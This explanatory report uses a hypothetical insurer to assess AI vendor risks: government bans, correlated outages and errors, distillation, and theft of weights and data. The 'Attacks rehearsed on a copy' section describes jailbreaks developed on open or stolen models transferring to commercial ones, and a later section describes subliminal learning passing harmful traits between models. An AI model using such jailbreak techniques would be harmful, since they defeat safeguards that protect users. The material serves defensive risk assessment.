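Being European would not have protected the insurer, because the order targeted foreigners. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If vendors learn to check nationality, a future order could cut off European insurers while their American competitors keep the model. According to the law firm Steptoe, global firms might also have to base access to each tool on citizenship instead of role.

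Customers elsewhere also noticed the precedent. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, expects governments to see security risks in future OpenAI and Google models, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*. He thinks the risk of a shutdown gives open-weight models a big advantage. Within two weeks, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. Other customers could not use the new models but kept access to those they already used.

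### The Pentagon's case against the whole company

Anthropic's terms barred the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded terms that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

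Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them as unlawful retaliation against a critic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). President Trump had also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic, and Hegseth had told military contractors to cut every commercial tie with the company. Lin blocked both orders, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

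On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about security in government purchasing. The majority held that a supplier with no bad motive can still be a risk under that law if it might alter its product to refuse some tasks. Anthropic had argued that it cannot reach or shut down Claude once the model runs on classified systems. The judges answered that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Any customer that runs a model on its own machines but relies on the developer for new versions is in the same position.

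On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to. The second designation stands until a court overturns it.

MeriTalk reported in April that contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it for other customers. The September ruling left that ban in place. A company that makes both military and civilian products therefore has to keep two separate sets of tools and find out whether any software it buys runs on Claude. The ban has no exemption for harmless uses, and the court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining what each contractor did with the model.

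For these contractors, Opus 4.8 is no more useful as a fallback than Fable 5. But they had months to move, while Anthropic's customers in June had an evening. With that much notice, the main problem is lock-in (the expense and delay of moving to another vendor) rather than a sudden stop.

Changing vendor may not end the problem. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar argument on behalf of technology companies, which would prefer a narrower law. The danger is greatest for contractors whose vendor restricts military use of its models. The hypothetical insurer has no defence work, so the designation affects it only through any damage to Anthropic's business, which Anthropic puts at billions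 of dollars.

### Ordinary outages

Most interruptions have no legal cause. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes a study by Ookla, a company that measures internet services. Ookla analysed 3.72 million American complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud services, made on its Downdetector website over the 471 days from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. It counted a day as a major disruption when a service received more than ten times its median number of daily complaints over the whole period.

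The four AI services had 6 such service-days (one service disrupted on one day) in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. That is a rise from under 2% to 14% of the 360 possible in a 90-day quarter. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini 7, Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2.

Claude's figure is probably inflated, because it had almost no complaints in early 2025, which lowered its median for the whole period. Suppose a service normally gets 10 complaints a day, so that the threshold is 100. If its user base then grows 20-fold and users complain no more often than before, it gets 200 complaints a day, and every day counts as a major disruption. ChatGPT always has many complaints, so it needs a very large number to cross its threshold, and its two days of major disruption do not prove that it was the most reliable. It also had four of the five largest spikes in the data, including about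 68,000 complaints on 2 December 2025.

Excluding Claude, the other three services had 12 disrupted service-days in early 2026, against at most 6 a year earlier. Disruption by this measure at least doubled, a more cautious estimate than the more than eightfold rise in the headline figures. Complaints also can't establish the cause, because when demand pushes users past their usage limits, it can look just like a full outage, as nocode.tech points out. The same article cites a Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam study of incident records from eight services, which found that Claude's disruptions were more frequent than ChatGPT's but shorter.

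Vendors' own figures make the problem look smaller. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 99.64% availability over 90 days for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. These figures may understate downtime because vendors decide what to count. Both sets of numbers also mainly describe the chat services that people use directly, whereas the invented insurer's software sends its requests through a separate connection.

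If that connection failed for 13 hours spread evenly over a quarter, about 3 hours would fall within working hours, assuming a 40-hour week. At the assumed €100,000 for an eight-hour day, they would cost the insurer about €39,000 a quarter, more than the €36,000 a year that the loss model gives for rare long cut-offs. The true cost is probably far lower, because a claim that arrives during a one-hour outage can usually wait until the afternoon. It would be higher if outages clustered in busy hours, which the insurer could check in its own logs, since they record the time of every failed request.

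## Why separate vendors can fail together

A second vendor helps in an outage only if it is working when the first one fails. The loss model above uses a guess that a fifth of each vendor's outage risk comes from causes that hit both, and that guess accounts for most of the estimated chance of a double failure. Nobody has a good measurement of the true share. There is more evidence on how vendors come to fail together. Vendors rent machines from the same companies, their models make the same mistakes, an attack on one model can work on another, and some models were trained on other models' answers.

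### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI) all had outages within the same few hours. Single outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once, as Walker (2026) pointed out that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway*.

| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | Cause the vendor gave |
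|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error, fixed at about 15:17; a second period of errors followed |

These times come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notices. All three services had problems at the same time for at most an hour and a half. OpenAI's notices give no cause for the second period of errors.

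The failures of Claude and Grok may have had a common cause. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, also rents out computers, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that it apologised that day to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceXAI, but it is unclear whether it was one of the partners affected. A stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026) shows that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists Anthropic as the user of a whole data centre in Memphis.

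A common cause for the Claude and Grok failures is plausible but unproven. They began within about seven minutes of each other, which is consistent with a common cause, but Claude's seems to have started first, and Anthropic has not named any outside supplier. If Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines, so a shared failure would have had to reach beyond that data centre.

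OpenAI's routing error looks like a separate problem. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that some users suggested people leaving Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT. That might explain the second period of errors, but nobody has confirmed it. CircleID reports that the public status pages of Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare showed no major incident at the time. Users also complained about Gemini, though Google acknowledged no fault.

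It is hard to rule out coincidence as the cause of the overlapping outages on 3 September. On the availability figures given earlier, ChatGPT is down 0.36% of the time and Claude's website 0.6%. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for about 11 minutes a year. On 3 September they overlapped for up to 93 minutes, or about eight years' worth. However, outages probably cluster in busy hours. If they all fell in the same third of the day, the expected overlap would triple to 34 minutes a year, and a 93-minute overlap every three years or so would not be surprising.

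CircleID observes that separate failures at the same time leave a customer without a fallback, just as a shared failure does. An older model from the same vendor would have been enough when the government suspended Fable 5 in June, but it would not have helped in September. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) shows that Opus 4.8 was among the affected Claude models and one of the last two to recover. The invented insurer would have done better with OpenAI as its fallback. Its claims assistant might have kept running, because the reports of OpenAI's trouble mention ChatGPT and Codex, not the connection that customers' own software uses.

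OpenAI (2026) traced an outage on 23 July to failed network maintenance at an outside infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic in and out of one region. After an initial recovery, the provider's automatic protection against floods of hostile traffic caused more errors. The errors lasted nearly seven hours in all, and this time they affected customers' software. OpenAI's account mentions no other AI vendor, but any vendor that depended on the same provider in that region could have failed at the same time.

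Customers can also create a common cause of failure by switching vendors at the same time. If two vendors carry equal traffic, one fails, and half of its customers move to the other at once, the second vendor's load rises by 50%. A fallback that passed every test under normal load may therefore be slow or unavailable when many customers need it at once.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

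A fallback can be running perfectly and still be wrong about the same claims as the main model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this with multiple-choice exams. For each pair of models they kept only the questions that both got wrong, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

agreement on errors = questions both got wrong with the same answer ÷ questions both got wrong

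They left out the questions that either model got right, because two good models agree on most questions by both answering correctly. If a question has k options, k − 1 of them are wrong, so two models picking wrong options at random would match with probability 1/(k − 1).

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Agreement by chance | Agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
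| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

Models are less likely to agree by chance in the second set because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair in that set agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs in the first.

Models from different companies matched less often, but the size of the effect varied between datasets. In the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often than two from different companies, and a shared architecture added another 7.6 points. In the HELM data, the same-company effect was only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. The HELM regression predicts about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation better than average. This is a problem for customers because the two models they consider will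 normally both be among the best.

Models from different companies can also be related in ways that are not public. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Random guessing is a generous standard of comparison, though. People who write exams include tempting wrong answers on purpose, and some questions are hard for everyone. Two students who have never met may both fail the last question. Nikhil Garg, who worked on the 2025 paper, later helped to write a strong criticism of such measurements. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same kinds of data with a formula from educational testing:

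P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

An item is one answer option of one question. Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Letting easiness vary between items removed most of the excess agreement, and some pairs of models became slightly less alike than independent ones.

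The same paper gives a reason to doubt that this result is as good for diversification as it seems. The formula infers which questions are hard from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a misconception, the question will just look hard. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared unrelated, and the relationship emerged only as the researchers added models from other companies. In the Hugging Face data, models still clustered by developer and family, which the paper treats as evidence of some real similarity.

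Much of this dispute doesn't matter to a customer. An insurer that wants to know how many bad decisions will get past two models needs the raw overlap in their errors, whatever causes it. The cause matters when the insurer looks for a better second model. A third vendor's model may avoid mistakes that come from a flaw the first two share, but it will make the same mistakes if the claims themselves are hard.

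### What extra models add

Voting among several models helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gives no way to tell which one. Part of the shortfall probably comes from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones, which an insurer could avoid.

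*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) expresses the loss as an effective number of forecasters. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the standard formula is:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, which makes them equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, two models with a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to 1.33.

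Combining different models works better than running copies of one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which reviews research on AI-written software, describes one experiment in which a majority vote among three versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if they failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the wording of the instructions.

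In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose the combination of models in advance. They collected answers to 100 open-ended questions from 38 models by 20 providers and compared them with a file-compression program. Two answers with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together than two with little in common. They subtracted the effects of length and character mix, then used what remained to measure how differently two models write.

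This measure modestly predicted which models would share wrong answers on ten unrelated exams. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for diversity got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the benefit is small partly because the available models are so similar, perhaps because developers use similar data and methods and distil one another's models.

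Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Shared failures can affect the public more than they affect any one company. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been independent. Similarly, a homeowner whom one insurer's model misjudges could get the same answer from the next five insurers. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, warns that insurers who reuse the same models come to depend on shared predictions as well as shared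 providers. The November 2026 study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen raises the same concern about insurers' clients.

### Attacks rehearsed on a copy

Someone who has a copy of a model can try any number of attacks on it without the vendor seeing. Every failed attempt on the vendor's own service leaves a log entry and may lead the vendor to close the account, so the attacker can test on the copy first and send the vendor only an attack that worked. This is useful only if an attack that works on the copy also works on the original.

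An attack developed on one model sometimes works on models from other vendors. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed attacks on small open models and tried them unchanged on commercial ones. The attacks got harmful answers to nearly nine in ten requests from GPT-3.5 and about half from GPT-4, but only 2% from Claude 2. The main open model, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers suggested that this might be why OpenAI's models were so much more vulnerable. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) later found that such attacks carried over poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models.

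Later work helps reconcile the two results. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 33 attacks on 20 open-weight models. An attack that worked on one model was more likely to work on another if the two processed ordinary text in a similar way. When the researchers trained one model on another's harmless answers, attacks transferred more often. This is direct evidence that distillation can pass on a weakness. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that attacks prepared on a base model worked best on models fine-tuned from it.

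The models in these experiments are old, and the tests concerned safeguards against harmful requests, not decisions about burst pipes. The exact percentages will not apply to current models, but the pattern of closely related models sharing the most weaknesses is more likely to last.

Theft of a vendor's base weights could endanger the hypothetical insurer even if the thief never accessed its files. A fraudster with the weights could prepare a claim document that misled the base model, and it might well mislead the insurer's fine-tuned version too. If the insurer's second model came from the same family, or was trained on the first model's answers, the same document might get past both.

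### When the second model learned from the first

A distilled model can look like an ideal second source because it behaves much like the original, costs less and comes from a different company. But because it behaves like the original, it can also make the same mistakes. In the hypothetical example of the insurer's assistant described earlier, the original got 64 of the 800 test claims wrong and the copy got 72 wrong. Both failed on 24 of the same claims. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about six.

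Most of this inheritance is simple. If the teacher wrongly refuses claims for slow leaks, the copier's training data will contain those refusals, and the student will learn them. A copier who checks the answers can remove some of the errors.

Checking training data does not always stop one model from passing its traits to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write only lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

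The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model or a closely matched one. It mostly disappeared between unrelated models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass traits to each other, apparently because both had started from the same initial weights.

A theorem in the paper helps to explain why. Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and a small step of training has moved the teacher by Δ_T. If the student takes one small enough step of training on the teacher's outputs, its own movement Δ_S satisfies:

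Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

The student therefore does not move away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The proof covers one small training step, and the experiments suggest something similar happens over a full run.

If a Chinese company trained its own base model on Claude's answers, that model would be unlikely to pick up Claude's traits through this hidden route, though it could still learn Claude's visible mistakes. The hidden route is a bigger concern when a customer uses one open-weight model to train another built on the same base model, since many models on Hugging Face descend from a small number of base models. It could also matter if the invented insurer used its vendor's own tools to distil a small backup model, depending on how closely the two base models matched.

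### Using a model that someone else may have copied

Whether a customer may use a model accused of illicit distillation depends mostly on contract and trade-secret law. A vendor's terms of service bind those who accepted them, and an insurer that downloads an open-weight model from the alleged copier does not accept the original vendor's terms by doing so. Copyright gives the vendor little help because it is doubtful that anyone owns the copyright in a model's answers.

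Trade-secret law could reach further. Under the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, using a secret is unlawful if the user knew, or ought to have known, that it came from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. American federal law has a similar rule. A court would first have to accept that the copied material was secret, which is hard to argue for answers that a vendor sells to anyone with an account. It is easier to argue for hidden reasoning, because vendors take steps to withhold it.

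The directive allows a court to order payment instead of a ban when the user acted in good faith. But the American agencies named six Chinese companies in their September warning, so a customer that adopts one of those companies' models now would find it harder to claim it didn't know about the alleged copying. The accusations are unproven, however, and the evidence that any particular model gained much from copying is weak. A court order against an ordinary customer therefore looks unlikely at present, though not impossible.

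The supply risk is probably greater. A cloud company could stop hosting the model to avoid trouble, or a government could forbid its own suppliers to use it, as the Pentagon did with Claude. A model running on the insurer's own machines would keep working, but the insurer might get no more corrections or new versions. Open-weight licences also usually disclaim liability, so the developer would not compensate a customer that had to stop using the model.

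### Measuring the overlap on a customer's own test set

Exam results are a poor guide to how two models will handle water damage claims, but the hypothetical insurer can compare the models on its 800 test claims. Suppose each claim has one of four outcomes: pay in full, pay in part, refuse, or refer to an investigator. The current assistant gets 64 claims wrong, and a candidate from a second vendor gets 80 wrong. They both get the same 40 claims wrong, and on 28 of those they make the same wrong decision.

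Tieman and Markou's measure divides the shared wrong answers by the cases in which at least one model is wrong. Here that is 64 + 80 − 40 = 104 claims, so the overlap is 28/104, or 27%. The overlap expected by chance is:

expected = p₁p₂ ÷ (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂) × h

The models' error rates, p₁ and p₂, are 8% and 10%, and h is the chance that two wrong answers match. With three equally tempting wrong outcomes h is 1/3, which gives an expected overlap of 1.6%. The corrected score is:

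κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.269 − 0.016) ÷ (1 − 0.016) = 0.26

A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means the models always fail together in the same way. Tieman and Markou estimate h from other models' wrong answers to the same questions, to account for some mistakes being tempting. Even if h were 70%, the insurer's score would fall only to 0.24, because most of the overlap comes from the models failing on the same claims.

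The insurer can then find out how much of that overlap is due to difficult claims. Senior handlers should mark these claims before they see any model's answers, which avoids the circular reasoning that Jo and colleagues describe. Suppose they mark 200 claims as difficult, and these include 52 of the assistant's errors and 64 of the candidate's. If the models' errors were independent within each group, both models would be wrong on about 17 claims (200 × 0.26 × 0.32 among the difficult ones, and hardly any among the rest), compared with 6.4 if the claims were not split by difficulty. Difficulty would therefore explain some of the 40 joint failures but leave about 23 unexplained.

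In daily work, the 28 shared wrong decisions matter most. At a thousand claims a day, the assistant makes about 80 errors. If the candidate checked every decision, it would disagree with 45 of those errors and miss the other 35, compared with only about three if the two systems' errors were independent. It would also raise about 50 false alarms.

These figures are rough, because chance alone could put the number of shared wrong decisions between about 18 and 38. A candidate with 24 is therefore not clearly better than one with 28. The insurer should also check that the shared errors really are errors before blaming the models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven exam questions on which at least 36 of 37 models agreed on the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

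A model sometimes answers the same question differently from one run to the next, so Tieman and Markou ran each exam five times and compared every run of one model with every run of the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring again whenever a vendor updates a model. At the assumed €0.10 a claim, five runs of both models on all 800 claims would cost the insurer about €800.

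## Protecting models and data against theft and copying

A second model with different faults lets work continue when the first one fails, but it does not protect secrets that the first vendor already holds. Protecting secrets takes other measures, and the cheapest are those taken before any data leaves the organisation.

### Before sending anything

Protection starts with an inventory, because an organisation cannot withhold or delete files it has forgotten. For each part of the claims assistant, the invented insurer would list what it sends, where copies stay, who can read them and what a thief could do with them. It might find that the vendor still stores the 40,000 training claims, even though the vendor finished the adapter months ago. An inventory does not prevent theft by itself, and it goes out of date whenever a developer adds a feature.

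The next step is to withhold data the task does not need. To draft a letter about a burst pipe, the model needs the policy terms, the date and a description of the damage, but not the policyholder's name or bank details. The insurer's software can replace these with placeholders such as "customer 1", keep the list of real names on its own systems, and put the names back when the draft returns. A thief who copied the vendor's logs would then get descriptions of the damage without the policyholders' names.

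Placeholders replace only the details that the software recognises. If it finds 98% of names and a typical claim contains five, about 10% of claims (1 − 0.98⁵) would still contain a name, or about 2,000 of the 21,000 in the vendor's logs. A description can also identify someone without naming them, such as the owner of the only bakery in a village. Removing too much can undermine fraud checks, which depend on noticing that one address appears in several claims. Using the same placeholder for an address every time preserves that link, but it also gives a thief more information to piece together.

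The fraud manual is harder to protect. Even if the insurer sends the vendor only the passages relevant to each claim, they add up over many claims. If the manual has 200 rules and each claim brings in three at random, the chance that a given rule stays unsent during a day of a thousand claims is (1 − 3/200)¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in three million. A thief who read that day's requests would almost certainly have the whole manual. In practice, rarely used rules would stay hidden longer. It would be safer to run the fraud rules as ordinary software on the insurer's own servers and send the model only the result, if it needs it. That takes programming, and rules that call for judgement about a policyholder's story can't easily be turned into software.

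Keeping one's own copies protects against loss of access, but not against theft. The invented insurer already keeps its training examples, test set and request logs, so it could train another adapter elsewhere. It should also record how the vendor trained the current adapter, including the settings and the base model version. Each copy can also be stolen, so the archive should not share servers or passwords with the assistant.

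### Settings at the vendor

If the vendor stopped keeping logs, an intruder who stayed for a week could take 5,000 claims instead of 26,000, as calculated earlier. However, the vendor's staff could no longer look up a failed request, so the customer would have to rely on its own logs. Zero retention also protects data better than a promise to delete it, which a court can override. In May 2025 an American court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted until September. The order did not affect business customers with a zero-retention arrangement, because OpenAI had stored nothing of theirs to preserve.

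The insurer could replace its single access key with four, one each for drafting letters, uploading documents, training and testing. The drafting key would not open any stored files. Some vendors also let customers tie a key to their own network addresses, so that a stolen copy does not work elsewhere. Restricting keys in these ways does not help against an intruder inside the insurer's or the vendor's servers.

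A daily spending cap on each key works better than the monthly cap considered earlier. The insurer normally spends €100 a day, so with a cap of €300 a thief could spend at most €200 a day. At €0.10 a claim, that buys 2,000 questions a day, so collecting 40,000 would take 20 days. A warning at €150 would probably alert somebody on the first day. But a patient copier who added only 200 questions a day would spend €20 and reach neither the warning level nor the cap. Legitimate claims could also reach the cap after a storm, so somebody has to be able to raise it at night.

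### Why encryption stops at the model

Vendors normally encrypt the files they store (encryption at rest), so someone who steals a disk or backup tape cannot read it. With customer-held encryption keys, the customer keeps the key in its own key store, and the vendor's system has to request it to open a file. If the customer refuses, the encrypted copies become unreadable, including backups that the vendor forgot to delete. That would be valuable if the vendor went bankrupt and a new owner acquired the files. But if the insurer lost its key, it would lose the adapter, and if its key store broke down, the assistant would stop working.

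Ordinary encryption does not protect data while a model is processing it. A language model converts text into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, which produces meaningless results if the text is still encrypted. The vendor's machine therefore has to decrypt the text first, and an intruder who controls that machine can copy the readable text from its memory. An intruder can also get past the encryption with a stolen employee login. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but they require too much computation to be practical for large models.

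The model itself can also give the text away without anyone breaking the encryption, as happened in the July campaign that OpenAI stopped.

Protected hardware, also known as confidential computing, reduces the risk of data theft. The processor and graphics chip keep data encrypted whenever it is outside their protected areas, so neither other software on the machine nor the cloud company's staff can read it. Before sending a claim, the insurer's software requests a signed statement from the hardware identifying the exact program that is running. It checks this against the expected version, then encrypts the claim so that only that program can open it. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to language models, and almost none for larger models.

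The hardware does not control what the approved program does with the text, so if the program writes claims to a log, an intruder can steal the log. The scheme also depends on the signature being genuine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from protected Intel and AMD machines, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. The attack requires physical access, so the main danger is from people who work in the data centre.

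### Running the model oneself

Self-hosting keeps the claims and the adapter away from the AI vendor but makes the customer's own servers the target. The invented insurer already stores the original claims on its servers, so self-hosting would not newly expose them there. The loss model counted only breaches at vendors. Suppose thieves also have a 6% chance each year of breaching the insurer, compared with 4% for the vendor. A breach at either company would now expose the past claims, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96 × 0.94, or 9.8%. Self-hosting would lower that chance to 6%. The adapter's risk would rise from 4% to 6%, because only the vendor has it now.

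These figures assume that the new machines don't make the insurer easier to break into. That is doubtful for a company that has never run such a system, since it would have more software to update and more people with administrator passwords.

An adapter is also easy to steal. A base model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about three hours, and somebody might notice. Copying an adapter 1% of that size takes less than two minutes, so limits on outgoing traffic protect adapters much less well than base models.

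The usual yardstick for the security of weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to attack them and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should withstand:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
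| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

They expected level 5 to take at least five years to reach, and to require help from governments.

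Developers have since used the levels to set themselves targets. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in February 2025, recommends level 2 for models that could seriously help someone carry out a cyberattack, and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Forecasters use the levels as shorthand for a company's security. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about the near future, the leading company is at level 2 when its model becomes worth stealing. RAND's report offers guidance and does not certify vendors, so a customer would still have to check a vendor's claim to be at level 3.

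If the invented insurer ran an open-weight model, it would have no reason to keep the base weights secret, but it would have to guard the adapter and the data. The most likely thieves are criminals and its own employees. That suggests it needs level 3, which is probably more than many ordinary companies manage. An insurer that can't reach that level would do better to leave the adapter with a vendor that can.

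### Limits on a public assistant

If the insurer launched the public chatbot mentioned earlier, which would tell policyholders whether their claims were likely to succeed, anyone with a policy could query the model.

A copy's abilities depend partly on how many answers the copier obtains, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, so query limits help. If each policyholder could ask about only ten claims a day, a dishonest rival with 20 policies would get 200 answers a day and need 200 days to collect 40,000. The limit works because every extra account costs a premium, so it would not protect a chatbot with free accounts.

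A fraudster needs far fewer answers. Suppose the chatbot reveals whether a claim will go straight to payment or to a human reviewer, and the threshold is somewhere below €10,000. By halving the range with each question, a fraudster could find the threshold to within €10 in ten questions, the allowance for one day. No workable limit on questions prevents this, so the insurer has to leave this information out of the chatbot's answers.

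Monitoring can catch copiers that the limits miss. The prompts in such campaigns often look harmless individually. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts pointed to copying. Some accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. The insurer could look for claims that differ in a single figure, or for accidents reported on policies that don't cover the item. Slow copiers with unrelated accounts would still get through, and some honest policyholders would look suspicious.

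The insurer could also make the answers less detailed. Exact fraud scores would make the model easier to copy, since 11 well-chosen queries can be enough to reproduce a simple scoring model. But a policyholder who is told only that a claim is unlikely to succeed can't correct a misunderstanding about the pipe.

### Making answers harder to learn from

Researchers have tried to alter answers so that people can still use them but a student model learns little. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine set-ups in March. Three paraphrased the answers to different degrees, three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of them with plausible wrong ones, two cut them short, and one removed the step-by-step reasoning. The copier sent 10,000 questions to a protected model, trained a smaller one on whatever came back, and tested it on mathematics, programming and conversation. Jiang expressed the result as a ratio:

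effectiveness of copying = score of the copy made from protected answers ÷ score of the copy made from unprotected answers

Across nine set-ups and three tests, 26 of the 27 ratios were between 0.93 and 1.03. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the copy's mathematics score fell only from 67.8% to 66.6%. Removing the reasoning cut the mathematics score to 31.4% but did not harm the copy's programming performance, perhaps because a program already contains its own logic.

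Removing the reasoning also cut the protected model's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. This is odd, because deleting the working from a finished response should not change whether its final answer is right. The deletion step may have lost or garbled many of the final answers. If so, the copy was trained on damaged material, and the 31.4% figure exaggerates what a vendor could achieve by hiding the reasoning and returning a correct answer.

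The other 26 ratios may make the protections look weaker than they are. Jiang deliberately chose an already capable student, and the ratio includes the ability it had before training. If a student scored 65% before copying and 68% after copying without the protection, a protection that stopped it from learning anything would still give a ratio of 0.96. The study is good evidence that these measures do not ruin a copier's model, but weaker evidence about how much of the copier's gain they prevent.

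Jiang's copier asks each question once and trains on every answer alike. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested one who adapts. The protection they started with, antidistillation sampling, steers a model away from the words that would teach a student most. Their copier responds by giving each answer a different weight in training:

weight of answer i ∝ exp(η × vᵢ)

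Here vᵢ estimates how much training on that answer would improve the student on a separate set of questions, and η sets how selective the copier is. If η is 0, all answers count equally. If η is 1, an answer whose value is 2 higher than another's counts about 7.4 times as much. Answers that the protection has filled with repetition get almost no weight, and the copier sends no extra queries.

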